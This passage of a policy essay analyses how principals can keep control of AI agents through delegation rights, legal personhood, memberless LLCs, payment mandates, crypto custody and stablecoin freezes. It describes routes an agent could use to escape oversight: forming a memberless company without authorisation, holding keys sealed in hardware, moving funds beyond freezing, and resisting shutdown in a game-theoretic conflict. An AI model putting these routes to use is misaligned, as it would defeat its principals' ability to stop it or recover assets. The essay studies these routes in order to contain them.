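Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply property-rights theory to this problem. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the privileges the account holder already has. The account holder can revoke this authority, and the agent represents the account holder without owning the account. The right does not entitle the agent to bypass security checks or collect data outside its task.

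Zhang and Xu's model has three parties: a user, an AI agent provider and a platform. Each first makes investments that no contract can specify. The user might design a workflow, the provider might adapt its agent to the site, and the platform might improve its fraud checks. The three then divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value. Zhang and Xu compare three regimes.

- Under platform control, the platform may refuse any automated proxy.
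- Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to use one.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets set standards, such as clear authorisation, records that others can audit, limits on how fast it sends requests, and security. It may refuse any agent that doesn't meet them.

The first result is that platform control discourages the user and the provider from investing, because the platform can shut them out afterwards. For example, suppose the user, provider and platform can earn 90 together. If the platform can shut the others out, all three are essential and each gets 30. If it can't, and the user and provider could earn 60 without its help, they get 40 each and the platform gets 10. Now suppose the user can make an improvement that costs 12 and adds 30 to both the 90 and the 60. The user's share rises by 10 if the platform can shut the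 others out and by 15 if it can't, so the improvement is worth making for the user only if the platform lacks that power.

Under user control, fraud, overloaded servers and leaks of other people's data may harm the platform or third parties. Zhang and Xu find that the provider spends too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit of preventing these harms.

Their third result is that certification gives compliant agents much the same protection as user control and leaves noncompliant agents under platform control. Their fourth is that the best regime depends on the site. User control suits cases where most of the value comes from the user's and provider's own work, especially if they have effective ways around a refusal. Platform control is better where privacy, identity checks or harm to others matter most. In their simulations, certification reduces the losses from both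 extremes. The simulations use illustrative numbers and do not estimate any real dispute, so they illustrate the argument but not the size of the benefit.

Certification would also remove one of the vetoes over an agent, because a marketplace that objected to a certified agent's bookings could not exclude it merely for being automated. The broker could still withdraw its permission, but that would not help if the broker was profiting from the harm the agent caused. Outsiders' protection would then depend on whether the standards covered that harm and whether someone checked compliance after the first test.

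### Ways to depend less on one vendor

The simplest remedy is to use several vendors. If the broker had already tested a second vendor's agents, so that switching to them cost $12,000 instead of $120,000, its floor would rise from $80,000 a month to $89,000. Cursor's position suggests that this can work. However, both vendors must be ready to take over the same job, and a second vendor adds little protection if both depend on the same cloud company or the same government's permission.

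The broker could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware. No vendor could then withdraw, change or retire the model. The broker would have to buy and maintain the machines, and accept a model a few months behind the best closed ones. It would also become the only company able to stop its agents quickly. Hart and Moore's reasoning supports this arrangement, but the broker's customers might prefer a vendor that could step in.

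Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds a copy of something and releases it if certain events occur. Software customers have long used escrow to get a program's source code if its maker goes bankrupt. A vendor could similarly deposit a model's weights with a third party, which would release them if the vendor stopped serving the broker for, say, 30 days.

Escrow is harder to arrange for AI models than for ordinary software. The broker would need enough accelerators to run the released weights. The vendor would risk losing control of its most valuable asset, because a customer with a copy could pass it on. The parties would also have to agree on which events trigger a release. A bankruptcy is fairly easy to identify, but a vendor that stopped service might claim that the broker had broken the rules. In a case like the Fable 5 suspension, the escrow company might have to obey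 the same government order as the vendor. Even a successful release would give the broker only an old version of the model, much as the Department of Defense could keep an installed copy of Claude without any right to the next one.

The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023, makes it easier to change cloud providers. Since September 2025, customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice, and the move must normally be completed within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The Act covers a broad class of cloud services, probably including many hosted AI models.

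A European broker could use these rules to take its records and other exportable data to a competitor. It could not take the vendor's weights, because the Act protects providers' trade secrets. Agents that worked well with one model might also need new instructions for another. The switching rules would have helped Cursor move its data away from OpenAI, but they do not require a vendor to keep serving a customer that wants to stay.

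## Legal standing: what an agent cannot do in its own name

If a vendor wrongly cuts off the freight broker's agents, the broker can sue but the agents can't, because they are not legal persons. Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Companies have it as well as people, so it doesn't depend on consciousness. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that the law treats a company as a legal actor but a program, however capable, as property.

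The broker can, however, stop its agents from using the broker's legal identity. This limits its losses as long as the agents can't find another identity. They might get one by controlling a company, or lawmakers might grant them rights.

### What an agent goes without

Suppose a carrier secretly offers the booking agent $50 in cryptocurrency for every load the agent sends it. The agent may be able to receive the money. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) pointed out that software can hold and spend bitcoin with a private key, without a bank account or any legal status.

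But the agent would not have title to the money, meaning ownership that courts protect. It could not sue a thief who copied the key and emptied the wallet, or the carrier if it stopped making the promised payments. The broker could probably claim the payments, since a human employee who took secret commissions would have to hand them over to their employer.

How much this matters depends on the deal. An agent that pays in advance for an hour of computing hardly needs a court, because either side can end the arrangement after an hour. A landlord who signs a five-year lease wants a tenant they can sue. Some trades, including freight broking, also require legal personhood, so the agents could not lawfully take over the broker's business even if they took its customers.

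### How an agent commits its principal

An agent that works in the broker's name has fewer of these problems because it can use the broker's legal standing, though it can also use it badly.

For human agents, the law starts from authority. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the choice probably falls within the assistant's actual authority. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act.

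Desai and Riedl argue that software is not an agent in this legal sense, because legal agency requires both sides to consent and software can't. Agency law also relies on penalties, such as lost pay and lawsuits, that don't deter a program. The program's user is still responsible, however. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that Bayern quotes, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, its user faces the same legal consequences as if any other tool had failed.

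Contracts made by software can also be valid. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. A federal law from 2000 likewise allows contracts that involve electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl mention briefly, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and awarded the passenger damages. The decision was about misleading information rather than a contract, and it doesn't bind other courts, but the argument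 would face the same difficulty elsewhere, because nobody can sue a chatbot that has no legal personhood.

An agent can therefore cost its principal more than the money it can reach. Suppose the broker keeps only $5,000 in the account its payment agent uses. Its pricing agent could still send 1,000 quotes in an hour, each $300 below cost. If shippers accepted them all, the broker would lose $300,000 by honouring them. In the formula for the residual bound, this loss belongs in K, the amount an agent can take or destroy at once. Courts often refuse to enforce a price that the buyer must have known was a mistake. That would help the broker if its agent quoted $24 for a $2,400 load, but probably not if it quoted $1,700 for a load that costs $2,000 to move.

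Cancelling the agent's credentials would stop new quotes but would not undo accepted ones. The agent's apparent authority may also continue after the broker cancels them. Shippers who have received valid quotes from the same email address for a year could reasonably rely on the next one, so the broker has to close the address or warn its customers. It could also state in its terms that no quote above a set amount is binding until an employee confirms it, but it would then lose some of the speed it uses agents for.

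Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because agents have to work through other companies' software. In one of their examples, a historian forgets to give her shopping agent a spending limit, and it tries to buy a rare book for $24 million. The purchase fails because it exceeds her credit card limit. They add that sellers can refuse to deal with an agent whose mistakes lead to too many returns. These checks work well against absurd purchases, but they would not catch a booking agent that pays $2,150 for a $2,000 truck, since the broker can afford the truck and the carrier is happy with the price.

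### State laws against AI personhood

AI systems have no legal rights in the United States, and several states have passed laws denying them legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay that opposes these laws, counts bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho passed the first law in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. That law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and its supporters were mainly worried about rights for nature. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

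It is less clear whether Tennessee has such a law. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, another critical essay, published in The Regulatory Review, listed the state's bill as pending in late June 2026. AI Frontiers listed Tennessee that September as the fourth state with such a law. Tennessee may have enacted the bill between those dates, or one of the lists may be wrong.

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill went to the state Senate but did not become law. BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking website, lists it as dead from 14 May.

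Because AI systems already lacked rights, these laws change little for now. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through their own decisions. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills it examined expires or provides for a review as the science of AI develops.

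Newer bills deal with property directly. Missouri's *HB 1769* would prevent the law from recognising an AI system as the owner, controller or title holder of property, including bank accounts and digital assets, according to the state House's official summary. It would attribute such assets to a person or legally recognised organisation responsible for developing, deploying or operating the AI. If the booking agent had collected $20,000 in secret commissions, the money would legally belong to such a person or organisation. Ohio's House Bill 469 would also bar AI from owning property, according to AI Frontiers.

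The Missouri bill would also make owners responsible for harm their AI causes, and failing to supervise it could count as negligence. If a parent company deliberately gave an AI subsidiary too little money to pay for the damage it causes, a court could hold the parent liable. This liability would give the broker a financial reason to stop an agent that harms only its customers.

None of this gives the broker a new way to find or seize money that an agent controls in practice. An ownership clause helps the broker win in court, but the broker still needs the key to the wallet to take the money. According to AI Frontiers, the laws already in force also don't address whether a corporation, which is a legal person, can be run by something that isn't one.

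### A company with no members

Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to run a company without human owners. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are generally not liable for its debts. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how an LLC makes decisions, and state laws let the people who write it choose most of its terms.

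Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps.

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's equipment and intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

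The company is a legal person even though the program still isn't, and nobody inside the company can overrule the program. The company can buy a house, sign a lease or sue a customer. It would need a way to respond to lawsuits, since a court can rule against a defendant who doesn't appear. Bayern suggests it could keep a lawyer on retainer from the start.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule isn't on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so an agreement could remove the limit. Even if it couldn't, the company would still exist after dissolution while it settled its affairs, which can take years.

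Bayern also describes a version that would satisfy laws requiring a company to have members. The founder creates two companies, A and B, with operating agreements that put the program in charge of both. A then becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, but no person owns either. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, doubts that the memberless version works under the laws Bayern cites, but accepts that the two-company version does. He calls the pair a "dyad".

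An agent can't start this process by itself, because only a legal person can be the founder. A sympathetic human could fill that role, and the broker might too. If the broker has given an agent the credentials for filing official forms, the agent could set up a company with the broker as founder and then file the broker's withdrawal. The broker, who never authorised this, could challenge it only after finding out. Once an agent controls one company, it can use that company to found others.

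### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would refuse to let software govern a company alone. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The statutes also refer repeatedly to members and managers who run the company. Even if the wording left a loophole, Scherer thinks judges would reject the result as absurd because legislators never meant to allow it.

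Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law describes situations in which an LLC continues for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no initial members and sets no default deadline for finding a member. Lawyers routinely form such companies in advance and hold them until a client needs one.

This answers the claim that a company without members is impossible. It answers the charge of absurdity less convincingly, because a company waiting for its first owner is different from one designed never to have an owner again. Bayern acknowledges the difference but thinks Scherer's reading of the statutes doesn't depend on it.

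Bayern's practical argument is stronger. A court is unlikely to consider the question until some time after the founder withdraws. Suppose a program's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who runs the company. Bayern asks what they could sue for, since the company has done them no harm, and what a judge would do with the house. Returning it to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair to the company. If the company had instead made a million small sales, a court could not realistically undo them.

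One willing state would also be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it governs itself. A program's company formed there could do business in the other states. Missouri's bill would forbid AI from serving as an officer, director or manager, "or similar role", of any company. But Bayern's operating agreement only requires the company to follow the program's decisions, without appointing the program to a role. A Missouri court would have to decide whether that counts as a similar role, and whether the ban covers companies formed in other states.

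### Human figureheads and smart contracts

A company can also have human members who can't interfere. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Any change to how the company runs needs the votes of 990 of them, and the organiser pays 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 can vote in favour, so the program stays in control. A simpler arrangement has four supporters as members and requires them to agree unanimously to any change. Leaving the founder as the only member is riskier for the program, because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the company's money.

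Such members are nominees, people who hold a position on paper while somebody or something else makes the decisions. The organiser could even list an invented member on the forms. Bayern points out that operating agreements are private, so outsiders would struggle to detect any of this. A program's company can also hire people for tasks that require a human. According to LoPucki, these employees could meet customers, open bank accounts and appear in court. The bank would still check the identity of whoever opened the account.

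Some states have laws designed for companies that rely on software. In 2021, Wyoming created a kind of LLC that smart contracts can manage. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, and carry out agreed steps automatically. The original law required that the contracts be updatable, which is a more useful safeguard if a person, rather than the program, controls the updates.

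If the broker's agent gains a company, it could move its dealings to the company's name and lease computers in that name even after the broker has cancelled its credentials. The broker could still sue the company and ask a court to seize what the agent took, and the state could dissolve the company. A court or an official can therefore still withdraw the agent's legal identity, but the broker can't do so itself, and the process takes months rather than minutes.

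LoPucki warns that companies run by software would do best in crime. A program can't be imprisoned, doesn't fear capture, and can copy itself. A company would give it a respectable identity, so the people it dealt with wouldn't have to know it was a program. He also expects governments to do little to stop this, because they compete to sell company registrations, which provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another.

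LoPucki also complained in 2018 that most states did not ask who owned the companies they registered, and that Congress had failed for nine years to make them ask. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting, so his argument about secrecy still has some force. It is less clear how much a company adds to the danger. A program that sells stolen data for cryptocurrency may not need one, and a company's name and registered address give the police information to investigate. Legal personhood would help a program most with crimes that look like ordinary business, such as posing as a freight broker that collects payments from shippers and never sends a truck.

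### Salib and Goldstein's case for rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that withholding legal rights from advanced AI is itself dangerous. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy. It applies to systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have at least moderate power to act in the world.

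Such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 percent. The prospect of replacement would give the AI a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals after someone has switched it off or changed them. Its resistance would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side's best strategy is to disable the other quickly and permanently.

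In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how one works, using illustrative numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans and the second is the AI's.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. This is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

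Salib and Goldstein reject two apparently simple solutions. Lawmakers could punish AI systems for bad behaviour, but a system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. Lawmakers could instead give AI a right not to be switched off without good reason. But as an AI grew more capable, it would have no reason to trust people to respect this right. The right would also benefit the AI only at people's expense, so it might not change the outcome.

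One proposal would give AI agents the rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. People and AIs could not rely on a peace treaty, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But they could make ordinary deals, such as people giving an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from such deals, and would lose all future ones if they fought.

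Let V be what each side expects to gain from future trade if both stay peaceful. The payoff from mutual peace rises from 3 to 3 + V, while the other payoffs stay the same. If the AI stays peaceful, humans now do better by staying peaceful too as long as 3 + V > 4, or V > 1. If trade is worth g a year to each side and has a probability s of continuing each year, then

V = g / (1 − s).

With g at 0.2 and a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, V is 2 and peace is the better choice. If the chance falls to 75 percent, V is 0.8 and attacking a peaceful opponent is better again. Peace therefore requires valuable trade that both sides expect to last.

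In this example, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace even with trade and a V of 2, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. Peace depends on each side believing that the other will choose it. Contract rights may help because small deals give each side a record of the other's behaviour before much is at stake.

The argument also assumes that people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI whose time is extremely valuable might pay people for simpler work rather than do it itself. This depends on AI labour staying scarce. If an AI could run another copy of itself for less than a person's wage, it would have no reason to hire the person.

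### Rights and the accumulation of power

An AI could use the same rights to earn money, buy computers and take over companies, which would make it better able to attack. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously but think the incentive to keep trading is strong enough that rights, where they make any difference, should on balance reduce the danger. In the example above, this holds only while the AI needs people as trading partners. An AI that used its profits to become self-sufficient would lower V and become more likely to win a conflict.

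AI Frontiers raises the same worry but notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status. It adds that copying makes the problem worse, because one company could create a very large number of digital persons.

If an agent could own property and sign contracts, courts could fine it, but its principal might find it harder to stop. An agent without property may be easy to stop because everything it uses belongs to somebody else. If the booking agent had $50,000 and the right to sign a lease, it could rent a server on the day the broker closed its cloud account. The agent might behave better for fear of losing the money, if it cared about money. If it misbehaved anyway, the broker would have to persuade a judge to act. AI Frontiers suggests that judges could bar lawbreaking AI from using compute. This would work much like the broker's own power to withdraw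 assets, except that a judge needs evidence and time.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is about systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a booking agent is not one. It gives little reason to grant rights to the broker's agents, which their owner can switch off without risking a war. AI Frontiers also argues that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood, but it favors narrow restrictions over permanent bans. It mentions a ban on AI access to bank accounts as one such restriction. If that ban covered accounts in a principal's name, it would also stop the broker's payment agent from operating.

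## Bank accounts, payment systems and cryptocurrency wallets

Even without a ban, no bank would open an account for the broker's payment agent, because a bank needs a customer it can identify. The agent instead pays carriers from the broker's account, and the broker can stop it by removing its login. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no identified customer, and any person or program with its secret key can spend the money. Custody, meaning who holds the keys or credentials that move the funds, therefore determines whether control of money limits the broker's losses.

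### Identified customers and secret keys

US rules require a bank to collect a new customer's name, address and identification number, and to check that they are genuine. If the customer is a company, the bank must usually also identify a person who controls it. That requirement would be a problem for the companies without human members that Bayern describes, although a nominee might solve it. The bank can later refuse a payment or close the account, and a court knows whom to hold responsible.

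A wallet's key is a very large secret number that its holder uses to sign payments. The computers that maintain the blockchain can check a signature without learning the key, and they move the money if the signature is valid, whoever made it. A program can create a new key in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission.

People can copy a wallet's key as easily as a model's weights, but they can't spend the same money twice. If the broker and its agent both have the key to a wallet with $20,000 in it, whoever moves the money to a new wallet first gets it. A broker that suspects its agent can keep the money by moving it first, but it would probably lose the money if the agent acted before it did.

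Regulators mostly require identity checks where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from a research initiative backed by the cryptocurrency industry, trace this to US Treasury guidance from 2013. The guidance treats companies that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency might never go through an exchange.

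### Buying shoes with a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an agent pay with a user's card without having free use of it. The user signs a mandate, a digital document that states what the agent may buy and on what terms. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

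In an example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user signs a one-hour permission for an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop for up to $200. The user can then leave, and the agent finds the shoes for $199.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase that it has yet to arrange. The checkout mandate specifies the shoes and the shop. The payment mandate sets the $200 limit and allows payment only to that shop. Both include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.
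2. A screen that the AI model doesn't control shows the mandates to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
3. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the shop sends back a signed order for $199.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order. Both contain a code computed from the order, which prevents anyone from using them for a different one.
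5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which could be the company behind the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the amount and the shop, then issues a token for this payment.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order matches what the user approved.
7. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandates and takes the money. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

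AP2's design assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, so it treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's technical specification, requires fixed code, rather than a language model, to make each check. If a malicious web page led the agent to try to spend $900 on shoes, the credential provider would refuse.

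Mandates can also cover repeated payments, with a total budget and a list of approved recipients. The broker spends about $20,000 each working day, paying for about ten loads at $2,000 each. If its card or bank supported such mandates, it could sign one every morning for up to $25,000, payable only to approved carriers. The payment agent could then take at most $25,000 in a day, instead of the $200,000 in the account. In the formula for the residual bound, K would fall by $175,000. But, like a credit card limit, the mandate wouldn't prevent modest overpayments for trucks.

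A spending limit also works only if someone other than the agent tracks the total. Under AP2, an agent should not use one open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. An agent that broke the rule could place two orders for $199, each within the $200 limit, and spend $398 unless the credential provider refused the second order.

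Cancelling a mandate early may also depend on the agent's own software. The documentation recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates, but the specification doesn't cover other ways of cancelling them. That is a good reason to make mandates expire quickly. A user who doesn't trust the software can still ask the bank to block the card.

If something goes wrong, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the shop sold. They are evidence about who should pay, but under AP2 the existing payment networks make that decision.

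### A one-cent payment by x402

The x402 protocol lets a program pay for something on the web without opening an account first. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers included because they expected browsers to pay for pages. Small payments never caught on, which Allen and colleagues attribute to the effort of deciding whether each article is worth a few cents. They suggest that agents could make such decisions quickly under rules the user sets once.

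The example in x402's technical specification is a request for market data that costs one cent, payable in USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, in this case the US dollar. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that developed x402, describes the payment process in nine steps.

1. The agent asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies that it requires payment, and gives the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay.
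3. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats its request with the authorization attached. In the example, the authorization is valid for 65 seconds and includes a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for sellers, to check the payment.
5. The facilitator checks the signature, amount, recipient and time limit, makes sure the wallet has enough money, and reports back.
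6. The server prepares the data.
7. The server asks the facilitator to complete the payment.
8. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and reports the result.
9. The server sends the data and confirms the payment.

Nobody in this exchange gives a name or approves the purchase. The specification also leaves budgets to the buyer's software, so any spending limit has to come from the wallet. Without one, an agent stuck in a loop and making 20 one-cent payments a second would spend $720 an hour, or $17,280 a day.

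A facilitator could refuse to handle an agent's payments, but this is a weak control because sellers can switch to another facilitator. Circle, which issues USDC, runs two facilitators and describes them as optional, since a seller can also check payments and deal with the blockchain without one.

AP2 and x402 can be used together. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase in which the user signs mandates and the agent pays through x402. An agent paying from a cryptocurrency wallet could therefore still need its user's permission, as long as the seller required a mandate.

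### Four kinds of custody

The table shows who controls the broker's money under four arrangements. In the last two, it assumes that nobody else has a copy of the key.

| Where the money is | Who can freeze it | Who can reverse a payment | Who can cap spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card account with limits | The broker, the bank or a court | The card issuer, through a dispute; bank transfers are harder to recall | The broker and the bank |
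| Wallet run by a provider | The provider or the stablecoin's issuer | Normally nobody, unless the recipient returns the money | The provider, using limits the broker sets |
| Wallet whose key the agent holds | The stablecoin's issuer; nobody if the money is bitcoin | Normally nobody, unless the recipient returns the money | Nobody directly, though the broker can limit how much it puts in |
| Key sealed in a trusted execution environment | The stablecoin's issuer; nobody if the money is bitcoin | Normally nobody, unless the recipient returns the money | Whoever writes the program's rules before sealing it |

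A bank account gives the broker the most control, but getting money back is less certain. The broker might dispute a card payment, but the issuer could answer that the broker authorised it by giving the agent the card details.

With a provider's wallet, the broker depends on another company but can still intervene. Coinbase launched such wallets for AI agents, called Agentic Wallets, in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, users can limit the size of each payment and the total an agent spends in a session. A session limit caps the total loss only if the agent can't start another session itself. If the limit were $500 a session, an agent that opened 40 sessions overnight could spend $20,000.

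The main difference from an ordinary wallet is that the agent never has the key. Erik Reppel, who leads engineering for Coinbase's developer platform, told the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM that "most agents with wallets just have a private key sitting on disk somewhere". He said that attackers were already exploiting such wallets and that people were losing access when their agents made mistakes. Coinbase had a product to sell, but the risk is real, because if an agent can read the key, anyone who tricks the agent may be able to get it too.

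According to Eco, which markets stablecoin services, Coinbase's version checks each payment the agent requests against the limits, and secure hardware in Amazon's cloud signs those that pass with a key that Coinbase has split into parts. The broker could lower the limits to stop the agent from spending, as long as the agent couldn't raise them again. However, the wallet depends on both Coinbase and Amazon, so an outage like the one that took Coinbase offline in October 2025 might stop the agent from paying anyone.

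If the agent holds the key itself, the broker can shut down the agent's computers but can't take back the money. One compromise is to give the agent a key that works only within certain rules. Allen and colleagues discuss spending caps and payment limits that a program on the blockchain enforces, as well as circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. The broker would keep its power over the money if only the broker could change the rules.

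### Keys that nobody can read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner and can certify which program is running inside. Coinbase protects users by keeping the wallet's key in such hardware, where the agent cannot access it. But someone could instead put the agent's program inside, let it create a key there, and leave no copy outside. Neither the person who started the agent nor the machine's owner could then read the key or change the payment rules.

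The machine's owner could still stop the agent by turning off the power, but this might leave the money out of everyone's reach. If the broker had put $20,000 in the sealed wallet, shutting down the agent for good would add $20,000 to the broker's switching costs, S in the formula, so the broker would tolerate slightly more diversion before acting. A designer could avoid this with a rule in the sealed program that returns the money to the broker on request.

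Allen and colleagues point out that users of a TEE must trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's secret key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware. The certificate shows only that a particular program ran, so if the code is secret, an outsider can't tell from the certificate whether the program is safe. Some have proposed that a language model inside a TEE inspect the secret code and publish a score, but Allen and colleagues list the reliability of such audits as an open question. A dishonest developer might write code designed to fool the model.

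### Who held Truth Terminal's keys?

A blockchain shows that the right key was used, but not whether a person or a program used it. This makes it easy to exaggerate how much an AI controls. Truth Terminal is a language model that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up in 2024 to post on the social network X. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts.

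In October 2024, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke that the AI model Truth Terminal had helped to spread. Truth Terminal promoted the cryptocurrency, and people sent tokens to a wallet associated with the model. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and some news stories called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

Press reports, however, described Ayrey as the person who controlled the wallets. If so, Truth Terminal had what the table calls a provider's wallet, with Ayrey as the provider. The model could make the tokens more valuable by talking about them, but it couldn't spend them unless he agreed. He could also have spent the money against its apparent wishes.

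Truth Terminal still had real influence. An agent that can persuade people to give it money may also be able to persuade the person with the keys to spend it, perhaps on more computing power. Taking away an agent's wallet doesn't remove this influence, but it does leave a person who can refuse to make a payment, which nobody can do if the agent has the only key.

### How stablecoin issuers freeze money

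An agent that holds its own key to escape its principal may still be using money that someone else can freeze. According to Allen and colleagues, most payments through x402 and similar systems use stablecoins, because an agent needs money with a predictable value. A few large companies issue most stablecoins and keep their dollar reserves in banks.

The issuer also controls the program that records how many tokens each blockchain address has. It can freeze an address's tokens by adding the address to a blocklist, which stops the program from transferring them. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the issuer of the stablecoin USDT, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to their rightful owner. This comes close to reversing a payment, though the original transfer stays on the blockchain.

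The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, allows a company to issue stablecoins for payments only if it has the technical ability to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or block their transfer, and if it obeys those orders. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also hold at least one dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for each dollar of tokens, and follow rules against money laundering. The law takes effect by 18 January 2027.

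All this helps the broker less than control of a bank account would. The broker can't freeze the tokens itself, so it has to persuade the issuer, the police or a court, and freezing works best when the money hasn't moved. If an agent takes $40,000 in USDC at two in the morning, then by the time the office opens at nine, the agent could have exchanged the tokens for bitcoin, which has no issuer, or spread them over hundreds of addresses that investigators would have to trace.

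The issuer's power to freeze wallets can also hurt a broker whose agents are behaving well. If the broker kept its working money in stablecoins and the issuer froze its wallet by mistake, the agents could not pay carriers until the issuer unfroze it.

### Money still needs a seller

Even if the broker has lost control of the agent's $40,000 and nobody can freeze it, sellers' rules still limit what the agent can buy. A trucking company that wants dollars in its bank account has no use for USDC unless it can exchange the tokens. A cloud company may ask for a card and proof of identity before it rents out a server.

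Identity checks have stopped AI systems in tests. Allen and colleagues cite 2025 research by Black and others on whether models could copy themselves onto other companies' computers. The models managed many of the steps, such as starting a server with a cloud provider, but failed to complete the whole process. They had particular trouble with identity verification. Newer models may do better, especially if an agent can pay a person to pass the check.

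The barrier also weakens as more sellers accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name. Circle says any service that software can reach over the web can become an x402 seller. If only market data vendors do so, an escaped agent could buy data but would have nowhere to run, whereas it could move if companies that rent out servers joined them. A government trying to contain such agents might therefore do so better through identity checks at server companies than through rules about wallets, though honest customers would have to pass the checks too.

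### How much agents spend this way

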